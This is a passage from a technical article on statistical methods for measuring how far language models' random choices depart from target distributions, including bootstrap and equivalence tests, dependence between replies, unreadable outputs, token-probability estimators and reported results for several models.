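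Some bootstrap plots are still valid. Garcia-Lorite and Merino resampled 300 replies to show how far smaller samples tend to stray from the frequencies in the full set. Their bands describe sampling noise around the model's own behaviour, so they are not confidence intervals for its distance from a target.

One proposed fix is to resample fewer than n replies. *Inference for Empirical Wasserstein Distances on Finite Spaces* (2016) does this for the Wasserstein distance, where the ordinary bootstrap fails for the same reason. The theory requires the resample to become a vanishing fraction of n as n grows, which gives little guidance on what size to use with 100 replies. The Bayesian method that Bowyer and colleagues recommend for scores based on several counts doesn't solve the problem for TV either. It simulates plausible values of π, none of which equals q exactly, so every simulated distance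 is positive.

The triangle inequality gives an interval that is always valid. With three actions and 100 replies, the concentration bound puts the true TV within 0.155 of the measured one with 95 percent confidence, or between 0 and 0.275 in the running example. This interval is nearly twice as wide as the bootstrap one. It includes zero even though all three tests rejected the target, because the bound has to hold for every possible π, while the tests have to hold only for π = q. With the same frequencies, the interval would need 167 replies to exclude zero.

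### Testing against a tolerance

No language model is likely to match a target exactly, so with enough replies a goodness-of-fit test will reject almost every model. It is often more useful to test whether the model is close enough. The experimenter chooses a tolerance ε, such as a TV of 0.05, and starts from the assumption that the model is at least that far from the target. She concludes that it is closer only if the replies give strong evidence against that assumption. Collecting too few replies therefore makes a model less likely to pass, whereas it makes a model more likely to pass an ordinary goodness-of-fit test.

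The tolerance should come from the use. For example, a TV below 0.05 changes any win rate by less than five percentage points.

Bastian and colleagues developed a test of this kind that works for distances with corners. They compare two samples with each other, but note that the method carries over easily to a single sample and a fixed target. In that version, the experimenter first checks that the measured TV is below ε, since otherwise the model cannot pass. Among all distributions whose TV from the target is exactly ε, she then finds the one that makes the observed replies most probable. She simulates many sets of n replies from it and computes their TVs. The model passes at the 5 percent level if its measured TV is below the 5th percentile of the simulated ones. Bastian and colleagues prove that, in large samples, a model outside the tolerance passes at most 5 percent of the time. When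 an action's probability exactly matches its target, the test can be slightly too strict. (Their distance is twice TV, so a tolerance of 0.05 in TV is 0.10 on their scale.)

Such a test needs a fairly large sample. If the target is a fair coin, the tolerance is 0.05 and the sample is 100 flips, a model passes only if it produces exactly 50 heads, which a perfect sampler does 8 percent of the time. A perfect sampler needs about 850 flips to have an 80 percent chance of passing.

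An experimenter can also report the smallest tolerance at which the model would pass, as an upper limit on the distance. In the running example, this limit is about 0.18. *New Equivalence Tests for Approximate Independence in Contingency Tables* (2026) computes a similar limit when testing whether two variables are nearly independent. In its simulations, some bootstrap versions of the test produced false matches more often than the nominal error rate allows, and the paper suggests using a smaller tolerance to compensate. Before relying on such a limit, the experimenter can check the error rate by simulating models whose distance from the target exactly equals the tolerance.

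## What if replies depend on each other or cannot be read?

The standard errors, baselines and p-values so far assume n independent draws from one unchanging π, each naming an action. With language models, every part of this assumption can fail, because earlier choices in a list affect later ones, a provider can change the model during an experiment, and some replies name no action. These failures can make a model look worse than it is, or better than a perfect sampler.

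### One long list or many separate calls

Asking for 1,000 choices in a single reply is much cheaper than sending 1,000 requests. Zhao and colleagues tested both methods on 11 models and 15 target distributions, which ranged from a coin with probability 0.7 to heavy-tailed distributions such as the Cauchy. They requested 1,000 values from each distribution, once as a single list (batch generation) and once through independent calls. A model passed a distribution if a chi-square or KS test gave a p-value above 0.01. A perfect sampler would pass all 15 about 86 percent of the time.

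With independent calls, ten of the 11 models passed no distributions, and Llama-4-Scout passed only the coin. In batches, GPT-4o passed six distributions, three models passed none, and the median pass rate was 7 percent, or one distribution. (An earlier version of the paper gave a median of 13 percent, but the published 7 percent agrees with its results for each model.) Models probably do better in batches because the earlier values in the list stay in context, so the model can avoid repeating them, whereas in separate calls it can give the same value every time.

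Batches beat independent calls less consistently on distance than on pass rate. For a uniform number between 0 and 1, Gemini-3-pro's Wasserstein distance was 0.01 in a batch and 0.20 with independent calls. The latter is not far below 0.25, the distance for a model that always answers 0.5. But averaged over all 15 distributions, three of the 11 models were closer to their targets with independent calls. Heavy-tailed distributions dominate this average because their distances are much larger. For DeepSeek-V3.2 and Kimi-K2, batches improved at first as the requested length grew from 50 values, then got worse beyond 1,000.

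GPT-4o's batch distance of 0.00004 on the coin doesn't establish how close its list came to the target of 0.7, because the experimenters probably measured distance to a random reference sample. With independent calls, five models were 0.32 away on the same coin, although a model that always answers 1 is only 0.30 from the target. A reference sample with about 68 percent ones would explain the extra 0.02. Using the exact target probabilities would avoid this extra noise.

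In the earlier *Do LLMs Play Dice?*, Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024) also preferred lists. They asked GPT-3.5 for 100 values in one reply and, separately, for 100 values one at a time within the same conversation, so neither method used independent calls. They judged the single reply generally similar or better and used it for the rest of their study. But its advantage was doubtful, because across five distributions and two prompts, the single reply had the higher average p-value in four comparisons and the lower one in five, with one tie.

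Models passed at similar rates in *Do LLMs Play Dice?* and in Zhao and colleagues' batches, although Zhao and colleagues thought the paper's findings, unlike their own, suggested that leading models could approximate their targets. In *Do LLMs Play Dice?*, pass rates averaged 11 percent over five models and five distributions, or 13 percent when the prompt also asked which distribution applied. In Zhao and colleagues' batches, models passed 18 of 165 tests, also 11 percent.

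This agreement may be partly luck, because the designs were so different. The earlier study used older models such as GPT-4 and Claude 2.1, and described everyday situations, like the number of babies born per hour, instead of naming the distribution. Its test was also more lenient. For a continuous target, a KS test on 100 values passes gaps up to at least 0.16, while one that compares 1,000 values with 1,000 reference draws passes gaps only up to about 0.07.

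Renda and colleagues found the opposite in 2023. For the LLaMA models, independent draws were generally closer to the target than draws in a list. Their lists had only ten values because longer ones made the smaller models repeat a few outputs. The lists also used different decoding settings, including a penalty on repeated tokens, so the comparison didn't isolate the effect of the list. Renda and colleagues warned that better settings might reverse their result.

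### Right frequencies, predictable choices

Suppose a model is asked to simulate 100 flips of a fair coin and writes heads, tails, heads, tails and so on. Half of the flips are heads, so TV, KL and JS are all zero, but anyone who notices the pattern can predict every later flip. The limit that TV places on an opponent's gain doesn't apply, because it holds only when past moves give no clue to the next one.

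Counting pairs of successive flips reveals the problem. Independent fair flips produce each of the four possible pairs with probability 0.25. The alternating sequence has 50 heads-tails pairs, 49 tails-heads pairs and no others, so the TV between its distribution of pairs and the target is 0.5.

Autocorrelation measures such patterns more generally. It is the correlation between a sequence and a copy of itself shifted by a fixed number of places, called the lag. With heads coded as 1 and tails as 0, the alternating sequence has an autocorrelation of −1 at every odd lag and +1 at every even lag. For n independent draws, the estimates are close to zero, with a standard error of about 1/√n. If the actions are names rather than numbers, the experimenter can calculate the autocorrelation for each action separately, coding that action as 1 and all the others as 0.

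Gu and colleagues, the Google DeepMind group behind the patrol experiment, asked Gemini-2.5-Pro for uniform digits from 0 to 9 in four ways.

| Method | Frequencies | Order |
|---|---|---|
| Independent calls | Far from uniform | Little autocorrelation |
| One digit per call, with all earlier digits in the prompt | Close to uniform | Slightly negative autocorrelation at lags of up to about ten |
| One digit per call, with only the last digit in the prompt | Far from uniform | Strong autocorrelation that changes sign at each lag |
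| One list of 1,024 digits | Sometimes close to uniform | Sometimes a cycle of ten digits |

For the independent calls, the chi-square test gave a p-value below 10^−300, as it did for Gemini-3.0-Pro and Qwen3-8B. Qwen3-32B was only slightly better, at about 10^−235. Putting all the earlier digits in the prompt mostly corrected the digit frequencies, but the model then tended to avoid the digit it had just produced, even though summaries of its reasoning correctly stated that the earlier digits were irrelevant. With only the last digit in the prompt, it mostly moved between 7 and either 1 or 2. None of the four methods worked for a Gaussian distribution.

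In some of the lists, the model settled into repeating the ten digits in one fixed order. If a list of 1,024 digits did this throughout, every digit would appear 102 or 103 times. Its TV from a uniform distribution would be 0.002, while a perfect sampler averages 0.037. A perfect sampler would produce such even counts in fewer than one run in a billion. The usual chi-square test would still pass the list because it rejects only counts that are too uneven, so a p-value extremely close to 1 is also a warning sign.

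Gu, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *D-Models and E-Models*, studied this problem by asking eight models for lists of hundreds of numbers and recording the probability of each number at every position. In one task, the target gave one of nine numbers a probability of 0.2 and the other eight 0.1 each. The published gaps are averages per number, which the table converts to TV.

| Model | Average TV at a single step | Average TV of the whole list |
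|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.82 | 0.05 |
| Mistral-Small | 0.22 | 0.16 |

DeepSeek-V3 produced the more accurate lists, even though it put nearly all the probability on a single next number in most steps. Mistral-Small's probabilities were closer to the target at each step, but its lists as a whole were further from it.

One possible explanation is that DeepSeek-V3 and similar models keep track of quotas, raising a number's probability when it has come up less often than its target share. *D-Models and E-Models* tests this idea and rejects it, because the correlation between a number's shortfall and the next change in its probability was below 0.1. The paper suggests instead that these models follow some overall plan. However, the test was for a response proportional to the shortfall, so it doesn't rule out every form of quota-keeping.

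### How many independent replies is a sequence worth?

Dependence changes the size of the sampling error. If each reply tends to repeat the previous one, 100 replies contain less information than 100 independent draws. The effective sample size is the number of independent draws that would give the same standard error. For a long sequence whose behaviour stays stable, it is

n / (1 + 2 × the sum of the autocorrelations at all lags).

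A coin might land heads half of the time in the long run but have a fixed chance of switching sides at each flip. If that chance is 0.25, the autocorrelations are 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 and so on, which add up to 1. The denominator is 3, so 100 flips estimate the share of heads about as precisely as 33 independent flips would. If the chance of switching is 0.75, the autocorrelations are −0.5, 0.25, −0.125 and so on, which add up to −1/3. The denominator is 1/3, so 100 flips are about as precise as 300 independent ones.

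| Chance of switching | Effective size of 100 flips | Average TV | Pearson's test rejects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 33 | 0.069 | 27% |
| 0.50 (independent) | 100 | 0.040 | 6% |
| 0.75 | 300 | 0.023 | 0.1% |

All three coins have the right long-run frequencies. The first looks biased in about a quarter of the tests. The third looks better than a perfect sampler, with an average excess TV of −0.017, because each run of heads soon ends and the counts stay close to 50. This pattern helps someone who wants a list with the right proportions, such as a test-writer placing the correct answers in one exam, but it is a fault if an opponent can see the earlier choices.

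An experimenter who requests choices in batches can avoid estimating autocorrelations by treating each list as one observation. For example, she could request ten lists of 100 choices, compute the share of rock in each, and divide the standard deviation of the ten shares by √10 to get a standard error. This works if the lists come from independent calls, even if the choices within a list depend on each other. Taking only the first choice from each list would also give independent draws, but from a different distribution. Gu and colleagues found that the first and second values of repeated batches did not follow the target, even for uniform digits.

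### When the model's distribution changes

Separate calls don't guarantee a fixed π. Suppose a provider updates its model halfway through 100 simulated flips of a fair coin. The old version gives 35 heads in 50 flips and the new one gives 15. The total is 50 heads, so the TV for the full sample is zero, although each version has a TV of 0.2. Comparing the two halves reveals the change because their frequencies differ by 0.40, about four standard errors. An experimenter should save the time of every call and request a fixed version of the model where the provider offers one. An experimenter comparing several prompts or models should also alternate between them, so that any update affects all of them at the same point.

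A changing π might also explain an odd result in Zhao and colleagues' study. They report that DeepSeek-V3.2 and Kimi-K2 drifted slowly away from the target as the number of independent calls grew, and suggest that larger samples expose a larger mismatch. But with independent draws from a fixed π, the average measured distance cannot rise with n. Removing each of the n replies in turn gives n smaller samples, and the full sample's frequencies are the average of theirs. The full sample's distance from the target is at most the average of the smaller samples' distances. More replies make a mismatch easier to detect but do not enlarge it, so the rise must have come from chance or from a change during the experiment.

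Caching causes a different problem. Some software stores the reply to a request and returns it again when the same request arrives, so 1,000 calls may contain only one real draw. Suppose that in the rock, paper and scissors example, a cache had returned each of 50 real replies twice. The counts 4, 14 and 82 would then come from real counts of 2, 7 and 41. The frequencies and TV would be unchanged, but G would fall from 8.63 to 4.32 and its p-value would rise from 0.013 to 0.12. (Storing only the model's calculations for a repeated prompt is harmless, because the model still samples each reply afresh.)

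Separate calls can also share random numbers. When Gu and colleagues let Gemini models run Python code, the models called a random number generator without setting its seed, the number from which it starts. The results were nearly the same each time, probably because the environment started every run with the same seed. Telling the models to use the current time as the seed helped. Gemini-3.0-Pro followed the instruction and sampled correctly, but Gemini-2.5 did not always do so. Calls made at almost the same moment could still favour certain numbers.

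Experimenters sometimes change π deliberately by paraphrasing the prompt, to check that a result doesn't depend on one wording. Then pooling the replies can hide opposite biases. Suppose two wordings of the rock, paper and scissors prompt each receive 100 replies.

| | Rock | Paper | Scissors | TV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First wording | 18 | 26 | 56 | 0.14 |
| Second wording | 2 | 14 | 84 | 0.14 |
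| Pooled | 20 | 40 | 140 | 0 |

Each wording has a TV about three times the perfect-sampler baseline of 0.046, but the pooled frequencies match the target exactly. When every wording has the same number of replies, the TV of the pooled frequencies cannot exceed the average TV of the separate wordings. For a user who always sends the same prompt, the relevant TV is 0.14. The pooled figure applies only when a system picks a wording at random for each request and the observer can't tell which one it used.

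Changing the order of the options has a similar effect. In the experiment by Gu and colleagues with left, right, up, down and fire, the actions the model chose most often were in third or fourth place under both orders. Shuffling the options before every call would spread this preference over all five actions. If the model's choice depended only on position, the result would be exactly uniform, but the randomness would come from the shuffling program. Shuffling would fail for a target of (0.1, 0.2, 0.7), because the result would still be uniform.

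### Replies that cannot be read

Suppose the model's true probabilities are 0.06 for rock, 0.12 for paper, 0.62 for scissors and 0.20 for a reply that the reading rule cannot assign to any action. The distance from the target (0.1, 0.2, 0.7) depends on how the experimenter handles the unreadable replies.

| Treatment | Rock | Paper | Scissors | Unreadable | TV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drop them | 0.075 | 0.150 | 0.775 | – | 0.075 |
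| Count them as a fourth action | 0.060 | 0.120 | 0.620 | 0.200 | 0.200 |
| Retry once, then count failures | 0.072 | 0.144 | 0.744 | 0.040 | 0.084 |
| Retry until readable | 0.075 | 0.150 | 0.775 | – | 0.075 |

With the unreadable replies dropped, the result measures how well the model chooses when it gives a usable answer. The sample is also smaller, so the perfect-sampler baseline should use the 80 or so readable replies, not the 100 calls.

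Counting unreadable replies as a fourth action measures how often the whole system does what the user asked. The target gives that category a probability of zero, so KL(p̂‖q) is infinite and TV is at least the unreadable share. Here TV is exactly 0.20, and it would also be 0.20 if the readable replies matched the target perfectly, so this treatment can hide the bias towards scissors.

Resending the same prompt until a readable reply arrives gives the same probabilities as dropping unreadable replies, if the calls are independent. It keeps the planned sample size but takes an average of 1.25 calls per action. The probabilities are no longer the same if the retry changes the prompt. For example, a reminder to answer with one word might make the model choose scissors on every retry. The probabilities would then be (0.06, 0.12, 0.82), with a TV of 0.12.

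The unreadable replies may also contain real choices that the rule missed. Suppose a model chooses exactly according to the target, but the rule fails on some scissors replies, and these failures make up 20 percent of all replies. The readable shares are 0.10, 0.20 and 0.50. If the experimenter drops the unreadable replies, she gets (0.125, 0.25, 0.625) and a TV of 0.075, although the model has no bias. Reading some of the failures by hand can reveal this. If she can't recover the missing choices, she can still calculate the range of possible TV values. In the table's example, TV is 0 if the unreadable replies contain 0.04 rock, 0.08 paper and 0.08 scissors, and 0.16 if they are all rock.

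Unreadable replies cause the most trouble when their number varies with the setting under study. Gu and colleagues found that at very high temperatures, their models often failed to put the number in the required box. Dropping those replies could make a high temperature look like an improvement when it mainly produces failures. In Zhao and colleagues' batch experiments at a temperature of 1.2, GPT-4o gave garbled output for three of the 15 distributions in five attempts each, and the researchers left those results blank. The model passed four distributions, which is 33 percent of the 12 readable ones but 27 percent of all 15.

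Long lists can also have the wrong length or missing values. Gu and colleagues asked Gemini-2.5-Pro for 1,024 values and sometimes received more than 10,000. Qwen3 models often replaced part of the list with an ellipsis, which made the full frequencies impossible to compute. Even a single choice can be ambiguous if the rule for extracting it searches the whole reply. In one example, a summary of Gemini-2.5-Pro's reasoning gave 3 as the choice, but its final answer was 8. The final answer is the action here, and the experimenter should set such rules before looking at the results.

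Renda and colleagues kept the two kinds of failure separate by reporting two numbers. They computed TV from the readable replies only and reported the share of replies that were readable as "containment". For the model in the table, TV would be 0.075 and containment 80 percent. If a report also gave the number of calls and the retry rule, a reader could calculate the other versions.

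## Can the model's own token probabilities replace repeated sampling?

Arabi and colleagues read π directly from a model's token probabilities for a coin whose two sides were each a single token. The same approach can work for actions that take several tokens, if the experimenter can read each token's probability.

### Adding up the strings

When an action takes several tokens, its probability is the product of the tokens' probabilities, each conditional on the tokens before it. Suppose a model should choose "move left" and "move right" with probability 0.4 each and "stay" with probability 0.2. Its first token is "move" with probability 0.80, "stay" with 0.12, "left" with 0.05 and anything else with 0.03. After "move", it writes "left" with probability 0.70 and "right" with 0.30. We assume that the reply always ends when the action is complete; otherwise each product would also include the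 probability of the end marker.

| String | Calculation | Probability | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| move left | 0.80 × 0.70 | 0.56 | Left |
| left | 0.05 | 0.05 | Left |
| move right | 0.80 × 0.30 | 0.24 | Right |
| stay | 0.12 | 0.12 | Stay |
| anything else | 1 − 0.97 | 0.03 | Other |

"Move left" and "left" mean the same action, so we add their probabilities to get 0.61. With "other" as a fourth action, TV is 0.21 + 0.03 = 0.24. This figure has no sampling error, so it needs no perfect-sampler baseline. Even a TV of 0.001 would be a real departure from the target.

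The first token alone would be misleading here. "Move" has a probability of 0.80, exactly the combined target for the two moves, although the model goes left two and a half times as often as right. (Baldelli and colleagues do the reverse calculation, turning probabilities for whole answers into a target for each next token.)

If there are too many strings to list, the experimenter can stop once the unlisted strings have a small total probability. Those strings can change TV by at most that total, whichever actions they mean. In the example, TV would be 0.21 if they all meant "move right" and 0.24 if they all meant "move left".

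KL behaves differently with exact probabilities than with samples. Apart from rounding, a model with no cutoff on unlikely tokens gives every token a positive probability, so "other" is never exactly zero and KL(π‖q) is always infinite. Dropping "other" and rescaling the rest gives 0.106 nats in the example. KL(q‖π) is always finite for such a model, and is 0.138 nats here. It can also be measured when an action is too rare to appear in any practical number of replies, because it can be calculated directly from a token probability as small as 10^−9.

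### Missing and misleading probabilities

Many commercial services return no token probabilities, or only the largest few. In their work on D-models and E-models, Gu and colleagues received probabilities for only the five most probable tokens from API models, so they set the rest to zero and rescaled. This did little harm for those models, because the five tokens held nearly all the probability. But on their nine-number target (0.2 for one number and 0.1 for each of the rest), a perfect sampler's top five would hold only 0.6, and rescaling them would give it a TV of 0.40 from the target. Reporting the missing probability is safer than rescaling.

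The probabilities must also be the ones the service actually samples from. A temperature of T raises each token's probability to the power 1/T, then rescales the results to sum to 1. At a temperature of 0.5, the example's probability of going left rises from 0.61 to 0.83, and TV rises from 0.24 to 0.43. Temperature applies at every token, not to the finished action probabilities. Settings that discard unlikely tokens can remove an action, which makes KL(q‖π) infinite again.

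Even a service that scores any string may not report the probabilities it uses when generating. In *Total Variation Distance Estimation in Autoregressive Models*, Price, Tian and colleagues (2026) tested two programs for running language models, vLLM and SGLang, on identical weights. They drew 500-token texts from each program, allowing only the 20 most probable tokens at each step. SGLang's scoring function assigned zero probability to 37 percent of SGLang's own texts, because scoring and generation follow different code paths. The problem disappeared when the researchers had the program generate each text again, forcing every token and recording that token's probability.

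The recorded probabilities can also vary slightly from call to call, depending on which other requests the computer processes at the same time. This noise inflates the measured TV, as sampling error does. Averaging the probabilities over repeated calls reduces the noise.

### Models that reason before answering

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. If that reasoning already contains a decision to play scissors, the probability of scissors in the answer is close to 1 whatever π is. Gu and colleagues at Google DeepMind therefore switched reasoning off before reading token probabilities, but a model may have a different π without its reasoning.

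Let P(x|z) be the probability of action x after trace z. Then

π(x) = the average of P(x|z) over the traces that the model writes.

An experimenter can't list all the traces but can sample n of them, calculate P(x|z) after each, and average the results. This reintroduces sampling error, but never more than counting the n final actions would.

Counting scores each trace as 1 if the model then chooses x and 0 otherwise, so the score has variance π(x)(1 − π(x)). P(x|z) has the same average, π(x), but it lies between 0 and 1, so its square is never larger than itself and the average of its square is at most π(x). The variance of P(x|z) is that average minus π(x)², so it is at most π(x) − π(x)², which is the variance for counting. The two variances are equal only if P(x|z) is always 0 or 1, meaning that every trace determines whether the model will choose x.

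For example, suppose the probability of scissors is 0.7 after half of the traces and 0.9 after the other half, so that π is 0.80. With 100 traces, counting has a standard error of 0.040 and averaging has one of 0.010. Matching that precision by counting would take 1,600 replies. If instead the probability of scissors is 1 after 80 percent of the traces and 0 after the rest, both methods have a standard error of 0.040. String Seed of Thought is close to the second case, since the random string and the arithmetic in the trace determine the action.

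If an experimenter averages P(x|z) across traces, the standard error should come from the spread of those values. The multinomial formula and the usual perfect-sampler baseline describe the noise in counts, so they would overstate the noise in this average.

### Long sequences of actions

If the patrol agent chooses ten servers in a row, there are 4^10, or about a million, possible sequences. Learning their probabilities by counting would take on the order of 400 million runs for an error of 0.05. With token probabilities, the experimenter can estimate TV without learning the whole distribution. She draws a sequence x from the model, calculates its probability under the model and the target, and gives it the score

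1 − q(x)/π(x), or zero if this is negative.

The average score is the sum of π(x) − q(x) over all the sequences that the model overproduces, which is TV. If the observed frequencies in the rock, paper and scissors example were the true π, only scissors would score above zero. Its score would be 1 − 0.70/0.82 = 0.146, and the model would play it 82 percent of the time, so the average score would be 0.12, the same TV as before.

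Since every score is between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality shows that 738 sequences are enough to estimate TV to within 0.05 with 95 percent confidence. This number doesn't depend on sequence length, although longer sequences take more work to score.

Price and colleagues use this estimator to compare two models that each generate n tokens. They count the queries made to the models. Each query submits the beginning of a text and returns either one sampled next token or the probabilities of all possible next tokens. K is the maximum number of possible next tokens, and ε is the permitted error in TV.

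| What a query returns | Queries needed, ignoring constants and logarithms |
|---|---|
| One sampled token | n²K/ε² |
| Exact probabilities | n/ε² |
| Probabilities with relative error σ | (n + n²σ²)/ε² |

For 500 tokens with 20 possibilities at each step, the first number is 10,000 times the second. The hidden constants could change that ratio, but in a test on a pair of artificial distributions with a known TV, sampling still took about 600 times as many queries to reach a typical error of 0.05. Sampling needs so many queries because the experimenter has to estimate each token's probability from repeated draws and then multiply the estimates, so their errors accumulate along the sequence. Price and colleagues limit the number of queries by combining many rough estimates with a few precise corrections.

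No method can improve on n/ε² queries by more than a constant factor. Two models might differ only in the last token of certain paths, and checking a path for such a difference takes about n queries. For sampled tokens, the best known lower bound is roughly nK/ε², so a faster method may exist.

These figures apply only if the experimenter can submit any partial sequence and ask for the next token. If a service returns only complete sequences, even testing whether two models are identical takes on the order of 2^(n/2) samples for sequences of n two-way choices. For long sequences of actions, access to the model's probabilities therefore matters far more than the number of samples.

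Small departures at each step can also add up to a large TV over a sequence. A coin that lands heads 55 percent of the time has a TV of 0.05 from a fair coin on one flip but about 0.38 over 100 flips. Price and colleagues measured a TV of 0.586 between vLLM and SGLang over 500 tokens, even though both ran the same weights. With other prompts it was as low as 0.37. A report of a sequence's TV should therefore state the sequence length, the prompt and the serving settings.

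### Estimating KL along a sequence

KL is easier to break into steps, because the KL divergence between two distributions over sequences is the sum of the average KL between their next-token distributions at each step. The 55 percent coin has a KL of 0.005 nats per flip, so its KL over 100 flips is 0.50 nats.

A simple way to estimate KL(π‖q) for sequences is to sample them from π and average ln(π(x)/q(x)). This estimate is unbiased, but it can vary widely, and it can be negative because the log ratio is negative for any sequence that the model produces less often than q does. Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025), in *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models*, keep the sampled sequences but replace the log ratio at each step with its average over all possible next tokens, which is the exact KL between the two next-token distributions at that step. Summing these values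 along each sequence and averaging over sequences gives an estimate that is still unbiased and never negative.

Replacing a random quantity with its average, given part of the data, is called Rao-Blackwellization. Averaging P(x|z) over traces is another example. Using it here takes little extra computation because the model has already calculated the probabilities, but it requires the full next-token distributions of both models. When that is impractical, *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) calculates the terms for the k most probable tokens exactly and samples one token to represent the rest.

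Amini and colleagues tested their estimator on the KL divergence between a GPT-2 model trained to write positive film reviews and the same model before that training. With one sampled review for each of 512 prompts, their estimator and the plain estimate both averaged 6.76, but theirs had a standard deviation of 0.11 rather than 0.16, which roughly halves the variance. A popular alternative that John Schulman proposed in 2020 averaged 6.28 with a standard deviation of 2.54. It is unbiased in theory, but it uses probability ratios that can become very large, and Amini and colleagues attribute its error to numerical instability.

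They also claimed to have proved that their estimator never has more variance than the plain one. *Estimating Great Expectations Under Autoregressive Language Models with Potentials* (Re, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) gives a counterexample. To see how the claim can fail, suppose a model should choose evenly among "move left", "move right" and "stay" but chooses evenly between "move left" and "stay". Either reply has a probability of 1/2 under the model and 1/3 under the target, so the plain estimate is always ln 1.5 ≈ 0.405, which is exactly right.

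The Rao-Blackwellized estimate instead adds up the KL at each step. The first token's KL is 0.059. After "move", the model always writes "left", while the target gives it a probability of one half, so the second step adds ln 2, or 0.693. After "stay", the second step adds nothing. The estimate is therefore 0.752 for "move left" and 0.059 for "stay", which is correct only on average. In the plain estimate, the first step's log ratio is low exactly when the second step's is high, so the two cancel. The Rao-Blackwellized estimate loses this cancellation because it averages over the first step.

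Such cases seem to be uncommon. Re and colleagues compared eight pairs of models, and the Rao-Blackwellized estimator had lower overall variance for every pair, although the plain estimate did better on 1.5 percent of the 4,096 prompts. The gain was largest for similar models. Between consecutive training rounds of a Gemma-2 model, it was equivalent to taking 9 to 17 times as many samples, while for a GPT-2 film-review pair the variance fell by only 14 percent. A weighted mix of the two estimates, with the weight fitted to the data, removed most of the remaining risk of doing worse than the plain estimate. Lower variance may matter less in training than in measurement, since *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (2026) found no measurable benefit from the estimator in its training runs.

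Re and colleagues apply the same idea to rare phrases. At each position in a sampled text, they calculate the probability that the phrase would come next, and they add these probabilities up rather than counting how often the phrase appears. With 4,000 texts from GPT-2, this gave a relative standard error of 20 percent or less for 80 percent of 7,647 phrases, while counting did so for 11 percent. None of the phrases of seven or more tokens appeared in four million sampled texts, but the method still gave an estimate for each. An experimenter could use it for an action that the model almost never takes, provided that the action corresponds to a fixed string.

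## How far are current models from their targets?

When a prompt gives the probabilities of two actions, most recent models choose the more probable one almost every time. Yang and Zhang asked Gemini 2.5 Pro to answer "1" with a stated probability and "0" otherwise, and made 100 independent calls at each probability. At a target of 0.45, only 2 percent of the replies were "1", which gives a TV of 0.43. A perfect sampler would average a TV of 0.04 over 100 calls, so sampling error explains almost none of the gap.

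The share of "1" stayed near zero for targets below one half and jumped to nearly 100 percent above it. It would have risen steadily with the target if the model had followed the instruction. Seven other models showed the same step, and setting Gemini's temperature to its maximum of 2 made almost no difference. A model that behaves like this has a TV equal to the smaller of the two target probabilities. Its TV is 0.49 when the target is 0.49 and 0.01 when the target is 0.01, so a study's average TV depends heavily on which targets it includes.

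Yang and Zhang sum up the curve in one number, S, which is four times the area between the curve and the correct straight line. With two actions, the gap at each target is the TV, so S is four times the average TV over all targets from 0 to 1. A curve that is a perfect step scores 1. Because of sampling error, a perfect sampler would score about 0.13 with 100 calls per target.

They also asked for several choices in one reply. The first choice still followed the step, with an S of 0.958, but later choices compensated for earlier ones. Over all the choices in a reply, Gemini's S was 0.501 with two choices, 0.246 with three and 0.138 with ten, where a perfect sampler would score about 0.04. The individual lists were further off than these averages suggest. At a target of 0.15, 98.8 percent of Qwen 3's ten-choice lists contained no "1" at all, compared with about 20 percent for a perfect sampler.

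When two actions each have a target of 0.5, neither is more probable, and the choice depends on the wording. Gemini chose "sun" over "moon" 98 percent of the time when the target for "sun" was 0.5, but never when it was 0.49. With three options, the models did not all pick the most probable one. When the targets for "0", "1" and "2" were 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, the share of "0" ranged from 0 to 100 percent across five models. In the gene-matching task, all five worked out that they should answer A 40 percent of the time, but almost never answered A.

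In November 2026, Foster ran a similar test on newer models, with nine targets between 0.01 and 0.99. Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash gave 120 replies per target. Three models that anyone can download, Gemma 4 31B, Qwen3.8 27B and Nemotron 3.5 Lightning, gave 480. Foster did not test the flagship models that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google released that autumn.

With reasoning on, the six models' average TVs were between 0.155 and 0.187, compared with 0.025 for a perfect sampler at 120 replies and 0.013 at 480. Haiku and Gemini chose the more probable action every time the probabilities were unequal, and Luna did so in 954 of 960 replies. When the rarer action's target probability is 0.01, 120 replies are too few to detect this error, but at 0.1 a perfect sampler has only about a three in a million chance of never choosing that action.

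Reasoning can make the choices less random. Qwen3.8's average TV was 0.091 when it answered immediately and 0.184 when it reasoned first. But when Nemotron answered immediately, it favoured whichever action the instruction named, choosing it 56 percent of the time even when that action's target probability was 1 percent.

Showing the models their previous choices replaced one error with another. When the target probability was one half, all 48 of Gemma 4's ten-choice sequences contained exactly five of each action, whereas independent draws would produce about 12 such sequences out of 48. Hu and colleagues describe a similar aversion to repetition in post-trained models and compare it to the gambler's fallacy, the belief that black is due after several reds in roulette.

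In Foster's matching game, the models also chose the wrong strategy. When one match was worth eight times the base prize, all six models chose the action that could win it in 95 to 99.7 percent of replies. The target was half, so the TV was at least 0.45. People chose that action 96 percent of the time in the original experiment. Foster read a sample of the replies. In all 48 from Gemma 4, Qwen3.8 and Haiku in the opponent's role, the model computed the equilibrium and then argued for a single action.

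### Describing a distribution and sampling from it

When a model simulates a survey, the target is the distribution of real people's answers, which the prompt usually doesn't state. Meister and colleagues measured the gap with TV and found that models estimated these distributions more accurately by writing out percentages than by generating sample answers. Token probabilities also understated how well the models could estimate the distributions.

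Jang and colleagues first tested GPT-4o on five stated targets with two to five options each, including a fair coin and an even choice among five numbers. They called the model 200 times on each target, and the average TV was 0.52. A perfect sampler would average about 0.04, and a model that always gave one of the most probable options would score 0.54. None of seven changes to the prompt, including step-by-step reasoning and an explicit sampling algorithm, brought the average below 0.43.

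Raising the temperature can't fix this. On some targets, the log probabilities of GPT-4o's two most probable tokens differed by more than 14 nats. Turning such a gap into a 70 to 30 split would require a temperature of about 17, and the interface allows at most 2.

When Jang and colleagues instead asked for either the probabilities or a list of example draws in a single reply, the average TV fell to 0.03. This result is less impressive when the prompt states the target, because the model can copy the probabilities, and a list of draws is batch generation, which lets the model balance its counts.

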